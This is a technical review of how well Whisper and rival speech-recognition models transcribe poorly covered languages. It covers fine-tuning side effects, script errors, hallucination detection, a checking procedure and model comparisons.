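Whisper became almost useless at transcribing Welsh, while its English and Spanish got only slightly worse on FLEURS. On English audiobooks, however, its word error rate rose from 3.7% to 8.8%. The researchers estimated which weights matter most for each language and found that Irish shares more of them with Welsh than with English or Spanish.

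The last column shows the effect of elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change weights that are important for an old language. The training program minimises

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new language, $\theta_i^{*}$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ estimates how important that weight is for the old language. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. It prevented less than half of the damage to Welsh and added 3.3 points to the WER in Irish.

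Mixing in training data from a language Whisper already knows can work better. Kwok, Yip and Chng (2024), in *Continual Learning Optimizations for Auto-regressive Decoder of Multilingual ASR systems*, trained Whisper small on ten hours of Esperanto. It learned Esperanto well, with a WER of 18.0%, but its English WER rose from 14.6% to 69.0%. When the team added one hour of English, the WER was 15.6% in English and 20.3% in Esperanto. Further changes to the training method lowered these to 15.1% and 18.4%.

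Those figures assume that the user sets the language token. When the model had to choose the token itself, the WER in English after ordinary fine-tuning was 90.6%, because the model tended to pick the new language whenever it was uncertain. New language tokens also sometimes appeared in the middle of a transcript and caused further errors.

Testing only in English can miss this damage. The Malay version of large-v2 that Zolkepli tested kept a WER of 3.5% on English audiobooks, but its median CER on FLEURS was 105%, and only two of the 58 languages had a CER below 15%.

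The models had to predict the language in this test, so wrong language tokens may account for some of the loss in accuracy. The version fine-tuned for Malay did worse even on real Malaysian speech, with a WER of 42.3% compared with 35.4% for the original.

LoRA avoids permanent forgetting because the original weights stay unchanged, and users can remove the added matrices when they need another language. While the matrices are in use, transcription of other languages can still get worse. Zolkepli trained 30 versions of large-v3 with LoRA on both the attention and feed-forward layers, mainly to reduce hallucinations. The average CER on FLEURS rose from 30.5% to between 38.1% and 83.9%, depending on the version.

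### Gains that shrink on other recordings

A fine-tuned model can also learn the microphones, speakers and sentences of one collection along with the language. Rahman had published a Whisper base model for Pashto with a WER of 14% on clips from Common Voice 20. In a later study, Rahman tested it on two other sets, along with four models trained on FLEURS:

| Model | Training data | WER, FLEURS | WER, Common Voice 24 |
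|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | Common Voice 20 | 59.0% | 35.0% |
| Whisper base | FLEURS | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| XLS-R | FLEURS | 51.9% | 70.7% |
| W2V-BERT | FLEURS | 35.4% | 32.5% |
| W2V-BERT with altered audio | FLEURS | 35.1% | 35.1% |

The model with the published WER of 14% got more than half the words wrong on FLEURS, where three models not fine-tuned for this purpose, including MMS, did better. Even on a newer version of Common Voice, its WER was two and a half times the published figure. Rahman did not record exactly which clips the original test used, so nobody can check whether that test was unusually easy.

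W2V-BERT, a larger self-supervised model, also had a published WER of about 14%. In Rahman's new test, its WER on FLEURS was 35.4% and its CER was 13.8%, so the published figure was probably a CER mislabeled as a WER.

Rahman attributes the last model's identical results on both sets to changes in the speed and noise of the training audio. But the other W2V-BERT model, for which Rahman mentions no such changes, did slightly better on Common Voice than on FLEURS, so the choice of model may explain the stability at least as well.

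Accuracy drops similarly when a model goes from spontaneous to read speech. *WaxalNet* tested its fine-tuned models on six languages that are also in FLEURS. Whisper small averaged a WER of 30.6% on spontaneous speech in these languages and 55.7% on the read speech in FLEURS. The two results were almost the same for Amharic, but the WER for Luganda rose from 24.9% to 64.0%.

Fine-tuning can make Whisper less accurate even in a language that had plenty of original training data. When de Zuazo and colleagues fine-tuned large-v3 on 435 hours of Spanish from Common Voice, its WER on Spanish audiobooks was 40% higher than the original model's.

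Mistakes in the process can also ruin the result. In *Challenges and Limitations of the Multilingual Pre-trained Model Whisper on Low-Resource Languages*, Lan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) describe their entry in a challenge for Hakka, a Chinese language spoken in Taiwan. The entry's character error rate (CER) was 75.6% in the preliminary round and 100% in the final.

The team found three problems. Their software transcribed only the first segment of long recordings, they had set the language to Chinese instead of Hakka, and they had not checked that the transcripts matched the recordings. The language setting is the least likely cause, since borrowed tokens work well in other fine-tuned models. The final error rate was exactly 100%, which a set of empty transcripts would also score, so it may be a poor measure of how well the model recognised Hakka.

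Other entries in the same challenge show that Whisper can learn Hakka. The system in *Optimizing Whisper Parameters and Training Data Processing* (2025) had a CER of 11.2% in the final. In *Applying Whisper Fine-tuning and Branchformer to Hakka Speech Recognition*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five sizes of Whisper and reached 7.55% on the test set with turbo.

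## What should be checked before using Whisper in a poorly covered language?

The most useful check is to have fluent speakers compare Whisper's output with recordings from the intended setting. Published error rates come mostly from sentences read aloud, and every automatic warning misses some kinds of failure. OpenAI's model card for *whisper-large-v3* strongly recommends such a test before deployment. For token-only and unlisted languages, the test should include other models, because several make far fewer errors than Whisper.

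### The checking procedure

1. Look up the language's group and its transcription hours. For a language with transcription hours, they give a rough first estimate of accuracy. A token-only or unlisted language will usually need fine-tuning or another model.
2. Collect recordings with the microphones, speakers and topics that the system will meet. Keep the pauses, the background noise and any switching between languages, because clean read speech hides loops and invented text. Fluent speakers should write the correct transcripts without seeing Whisper's output, which could influence what they hear.
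3. Set the language token by hand. If speakers often switch languages, also test the model with the token it predicts. For an unlisted language, try several tokens on part of the recordings and use the rest for the final score, since the closest relative's token is not always the best.
4. Run the same model version, software and settings as the finished system. Whisper's safeguards against bad windows may be missing, as they are in vLLM. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the user has to switch them on, and the compression check there counts tokens instead of bytes, with a limit of 1.35 in OpenAI's example instead of 2.4.
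5. Calculate the word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER) for each speaker as well as overall, with a normaliser that keeps vowel signs.
6. Check every output automatically for the wrong script, loops and missing text.
7. Ask fluent speakers to listen to a random sample of clips and mark invented sentences, because Atwany and colleagues found that WER and CER often fail to reveal them.

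Loops should be counted separately because a few of them can greatly raise the average word error rate (WER). A Malay version of turbo repeated a token six or more times in a row in roughly 1% of clips of Malaysian speech. When Zolkepli removed those clips, the model's WER fell from 60.7% to 33.9%. A developer who saw only the first figure might reject a model whose main fault is easy to detect. However, a loop check can also flag real repetition, such as a speaker saying "no" six times.

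### How many clips to check

A few hundred clips are enough to estimate the WER. *WaxalNet* compared results on random samples of 500 clips per language with results on the full test sets. For a single language, the two differed by about half a percentage point on average and by at most 3.1 points.

Rare failures need a larger sample. Suppose reviewers listen to 300 random clips and find no invented sentence. If the true share of clips with invented sentences is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

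$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%$$

If reviewers find no invented sentences in $n$ clips, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). After 300 such clips, the rate could still be about 1%, and a system that transcribes 10,000 clips would then invent sentences in about 100 of them. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, reviewers would have to find no invented sentences in 3,000 clips.

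The rule assumes that the clips are independent and that the reviewers notice every invented sentence. Three hundred clips from five speakers provide less evidence than the same number from a hundred speakers. If reviewers notice only four in five invented sentences, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Estimating how often a model fails requires a random sample, but a targeted sample shows more quickly how it fails. For *WaxalNet*, native speakers reviewed 40 clips per language and model, half from the best-scoring quarter and half from the worst. They found endless loops in 14 of the 19 languages, although loops appeared in only about 1% of the fine-tuned Whisper models' outputs when counted automatically over the full test sets.

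### Script checks

A script check needs no correct transcript, so it can run on every output after deployment. Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, defines a script fidelity rate for each output:

$$\text{SFR}=\frac{\text{characters in the expected script}}{\text{all characters except spaces and punctuation}}$$

The score for a language is the average over its clips. Rahman calculated it for ten models and ten languages on FLEURS, with the correct language set. In 21 of the 100 combinations, the average was below 10%, and 20 of those involved Whisper. These are some of the results:

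| Language | small | medium | large-v2 | large-v3 | turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 100% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Bengali | 0% | 3% | 1% | 96% | 95% |
| Malayalam | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 13% |
| Somali | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| Georgian | 16% | 94% | 41% | 100% | 97% |
| Pashto | 97% | 34% | 71% | 100% | 99% |

Large-v3 wrote mostly Devanagari for 90% of the Malayalam clips, so a Malayalam reader could not use the transcripts even where the sounds were right. A developer should also repeat the check after changing versions. In Georgian, the score rose from 41% with large-v2 to nearly 100% with large-v3, but WER was above 68% for both versions and did not reveal the change.

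Most combinations scored either below 10% or above 90%, so the exact alarm threshold matters little. Rahman suggests investigating when the average for a language falls below, say, 80%.

The check does not distinguish between languages that share a script. Large-v3 scores almost 100% on Pashto, but Rahman's stricter test showed that it almost never writes the letters specific to Pashto. For such languages, the check should test for the letters that distinguish them.

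A high score also doesn't mean the words are correct. Whisper tiny wrote 99% of its Somali characters in the right script but had a WER of 458% because it kept repeating text. The average leaves out empty outputs because they have no characters to count, so a model that skips half the speech can still score 100%. When speakers mix languages, the check can also wrongly flag foreign words that are written correctly.

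Software that identifies the language of a text can catch some of these errors. For example, a language detector would probably recognise a Malay sentence that Whisper wrote for Khasi speech, even though both languages use Latin letters. This works only for languages that the detector supports. Rahman ran a detector on transcripts from Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. It correctly labelled 98% of the Urdu transcripts, but it labelled 99% of the Pashto ones as Persian because it does not support Pashto. It also labelled 83% of the Georgian transcripts as Estonian, although almost all the text was in Georgian script. Developers should therefore test a detector on correct text in the language before relying on its warnings.

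### Confidence scores

Software can flag text that Whisper gave a low average probability, but this misses errors that Whisper gave a high probability. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) found that in heavy noise, 10% to 20% of Whisper's tokens were wrong despite having a probability above 70%. Liang and colleagues found that confidence is lower in languages with fewer training hours, so a threshold chosen for English could also flag many correct transcripts in Basque.

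Sudden changes in confidence are more informative than the probabilities alone. *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts* (Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf, 2026) describes a hallucination classifier that uses sharp drops in confidence between neighbouring tokens as well as the probabilities. Its average precision on FLEURS was 0.64, significantly better than the baseline. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all possible thresholds, so a score of 0.64 means that many are still false.

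This score also depends on how common errors are. A classifier that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the share of errors in the data, so 0.64 would be a poor result in a language where Whisper gets most words wrong. The method may also miss stock phrases such as "thanks for watching", because the model can produce the whole phrase with steady confidence.

Another approach tests whether the transcript depends on the audio. *Residual Stream Contrast* feeds Whisper's transcript back through the decoder twice, once with the recording and once with blank audio. If the decoder's internal values hardly change, the text probably did not come from the recording. In a test on 325 examples, this method caught 82% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5% of the other transcripts.

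Even at this accuracy, most alarms would be false if hallucinations were rare. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained one, the method would flag 82 of them and 495 of the other 9,900, so only one alarm in seven would be correct. Reviewers could still save time by listening to 577 clips instead of 10,000. But the method cannot detect text that is wrong but still depends on the audio, such as Malayalam speech written in Devanagari. It also needs access to the model's internal values, which paid transcription services do not usually provide.

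### Other models

Meta has released three open models or model families that cover many languages. The table compares them with Whisper and two NVIDIA models, using details from Zolkepli, *WaxalNet* and *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), Meta's paper on its newest system.

| Model | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 100 | MIT for the code, Apache 2.0 for the model |
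| MMS | over 1,100 | Non-commercial (CC BY-NC) |
| SeamlessM4T-v2 | about 100 | Non-commercial (CC BY-NC) |
| Omnilingual ASR | over 1,600 | Open source |
| Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 | 25 | CC BY, commercial use allowed |

The results of Singh and colleagues on FLEURS and Common Voice allow a broad comparison. Omnilingual's largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had a lower CER than Whisper large-v3 in 76 of 102 languages, including all 33 that are token-only or unlisted. Whisper was better in 25, mostly widely spoken languages such as English, Russian and Korean. These are the median CERs for each group, calculated from the individual results:

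| Languages | Whisper large-v3 | MMS-1B | Omnilingual-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 transcription-trained languages and Cantonese | 7.1% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| 14 token-only languages | 34.1% | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| 19 unlisted languages | 41.6% | 8.4% | 7.0% |

Two features of the test favour Meta's models. The ban on repeated three-token sequences hurts Whisper in scripts that need several tokens per letter, but only three of the 33 languages (Amharic, Assamese and Oriya) use such scripts, so the ban cannot explain the gap. Meta's models may also have been trained on recordings from the same collections as the test recordings. If so, they would do less well on recordings from elsewhere.

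Some results were also much worse than the averages. Omnilingual-7B had a CER of 83.1% in Urdu and 46.0% in Hindi, compared with 8.1% and 11.9% for Whisper and below 10% in both for MMS. Omnilingual-7B may have confused the scripts of these two similar-sounding languages, but Singh and colleagues do not explain the result.

*WaxalNet* offers an independent test on spontaneous speech. The models in this table had no training on its recordings, and a dash means that there is no result because the model does not support the language:

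| Language | Whisper large-v3 | MMS-1B | SeamlessM4T-v2 | Omnilingual-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 117.3% | 50.5% | 99.0% | 34.1% |
| Shona | 110.8% | 33.3% | 86.4% | 25.4% |
| Lingala | 78.4% | 29.5% | – | 35.3% |
| Malagasy | 100.8% | 41.0% | – | 21.8% |
| Luganda | – | 32.2% | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Oromo | – | 31.9% | 106.9% | 44.6% |
| Wolaytta | – | – | – | 85.2% |

No model is best in every language. SeamlessM4T has the lowest WER in Luganda but by far the highest of the three in Oromo. Omnilingual lists Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, but gets most of its words wrong, so neither a place on a model's language list nor a language token in Whisper guarantees accuracy.

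Keren and colleagues designed one version of Omnilingual to transcribe a new language from a few transcribed examples, without being trained on it. *WaxalNet* gave this version ten examples in each of seven languages. Its WER was lower than that of a small Omnilingual model given no examples, but on average 19 percentage points higher than that of small models fine-tuned on each language. Omnilingual had already trained on all seven languages, so the results could be worse for a completely new one.

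Some of these models also need more powerful hardware. In *WaxalNet*'s test on a single processor thread, a 1.6-billion-parameter Omnilingual model with a token-by-token decoder took more than four minutes to transcribe one minute of speech and used 10.5 GB of memory. A smaller version that labels each stretch of audio separately took about 16 seconds and used 3.2 GB. This second kind of decoder cannot loop endlessly, because it outputs at most one token per stretch of audio.

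Newer general-purpose models are not always better than Whisper. In Singh and colleagues' results, Qwen3-ASR had a higher CER than Whisper large-v3 in 29 of the 33 token-only and unlisted languages, although capital letters and punctuation raised its CER. *LoASR-Bench* (2026) tested models on 25 languages with little data and found that Qwen3-Omni, a larger Alibaba model, did better than Whisper but still often confused scripts and languages.

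Models that follow written instructions may be easier to correct. When Rahman named the language and script in the instructions for Gemma 4 E2B, its average script fidelity across ten languages rose from 71.2% to 97.7%, and its script fidelity in Urdu rose from 6.5% to 97.0%. WER fell in nine of the ten languages but stayed high in several.

There is less evidence on OpenAI's newer transcription models. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports average error rates on FLEURS of 10.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe, 7.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.6% for Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Alibaba has an interest in the comparison, and an average can hide very poor results in individual languages. None of the comparisons above includes gpt-transcribe, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for its Whisper service. Anyone who switches to it for a poorly covered language should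 repeat the procedure.

### Reasons to stay with Whisper

Zolkepli argues that Whisper remains the practical choice for many developers because of its coverage, licence, handling of mixed speech and wide use. The licence is the strongest of these arguments, because it allows commercial use, which the licences of MMS and SeamlessM4T prohibit. Wide use also helps, because it gives developers many compatible tools. Large-v3 has about 4.6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 301,000 for SeamlessM4T-v2.

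Whisper covers more languages than some rivals, but not all. NVIDIA's Canary has a lower average WER than large-v3 on the 25 European languages Canary covers (8.1% versus 9.9%), but it does not support Hindi or Swahili. Omnilingual covers far more languages than Whisper.

The evidence on speech that mixes languages is weaker. Zolkepli writes that developers choose Whisper because it handles changes of language within a recording, but does not compare it with other models on this. Setting the language token to Malay made large-v3 worse on recordings that mixed Malay and English, so the advantage may depend on letting the model predict the token. *WaxalNet*'s instructions for reviewers include a Yoruba example in which Whisper recognises English words well but drops tone marks, while MMS deletes or garbles the English. The example shows reviewers how to describe errors and does not measure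 how common they are.

Developers can also keep their Whisper software and replace only the model. Singh and colleagues released models fine-tuned from large-v3 for each of 102 languages. The better of their two main versions beat the original model in 77 languages and Omnilingual-7B in 42. In Irish, the CER fell from 77.1% to 15.7%, compared with 20.8% for Omnilingual. But it rose from 1.9% to 29.0% in Finnish and from 20.3% to 49.2% in Marathi, so these models need the same checks as the original. Each model also suits only one language, so the user has to know the language in advance.

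### Training other models on Whisper's output

Whisper's errors can spread to models trained on its transcripts. Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster model, was trained on transcripts generated by Whisper, and Kotoba-Whisper used the same method for Japanese. NVIDIA used Whisper to transcribe much of Granary, a collection of speech in 25 European languages, and trained Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 on it.

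All of these projects filter the transcripts first. Distil-Whisper kept only transcripts with a low enough WER, but measuring WER requires an existing transcript, which most recordings in poorly covered languages lack. Granary's filters remove known hallucinations using lists of about 3,000 phrases in 23 languages. Such filters can delete obvious loops and stock phrases, and they improve the training data.

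Filters that check for loops, stock phrases and, at a basic level, the wrong script are much less likely to remove errors that look like normal text. If Whisper always replaces a Pashto letter with a similar Arabic one, the transcript can pass all three checks. A new model trained on thousands of such transcripts would learn the wrong spelling. Comparing the output with that of a second Whisper model would not help if both make the same mistake.

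Using Whisper to judge other data has the same limit. Zolkepli used large-v3 to check whether synthetic voices had pronounced phrases correctly, but excluded nine languages because Whisper's own error rate in them was too high. In Burmese, its character error rate on real speech was 88%.

Zolkepli also argues that filtering does not remove the tendency to invent text. A filter deletes a clip of music that Whisper has labelled "thank you for watching", but it does not replace the label with an empty transcript, so the new model never learns to write nothing for music. This is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test Distil-Whisper or NVIDIA's models, so the study does not show how much of the problem they inherited.

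Adding clips without speech to a model's training data can make the model miss real speech. NVIDIA added such clips for Canary, and the company Mesolitica did the same for its Malay version of turbo. Mesolitica's model invented words on 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 59.5% for the original turbo. But it recognised only 41.1% of stock phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, down from 68.0%, and it wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips with repeated speech.

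Zolkepli trained Whisper on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts, and on synthetic voices saying the stock phrases. With the best version of large-v3, the share of silent clips given invented words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, and the share of spoken phrases recognised rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. However, average CER across 58 languages also rose, from 30.5% to 39.8%. Anyone who chooses a model because it rarely invents text should also test how much real speech it deletes, and in which languages.

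### Uses where errors matter

OpenAI advises against using Whisper in high-risk settings such as decision-making, where errors in a transcript can seriously affect the outcome. It also warns that hallucinations and repetition may be worse in languages with little training data. *WaxalNet* likewise describes the error rates of its own fine-tuned models as too high for healthcare without further validation.

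The best-documented evidence of harmful content in Whisper's transcripts still comes from the AphasiaBank study, which tested Whisper on English research recordings. None of the studies discussed here followed a hospital, asylum office or police force using Whisper in a poorly covered language, so they cannot show how often such errors have affected real decisions.

Even a low rate would matter in a long interview. An hour of speech fills 120 windows of 30 seconds. If each window independently had a 1% chance of containing an invented sentence, the chance of at least one in the whole interview would be

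$$1-0.99^{120}\approx 70\%$$

A caseworker who does not speak the language could not tell which sentence it was. In such settings, a fluent speaker should check the whole transcript against the recording, and the organisation should keep the recording so the person interviewed can dispute the transcript.
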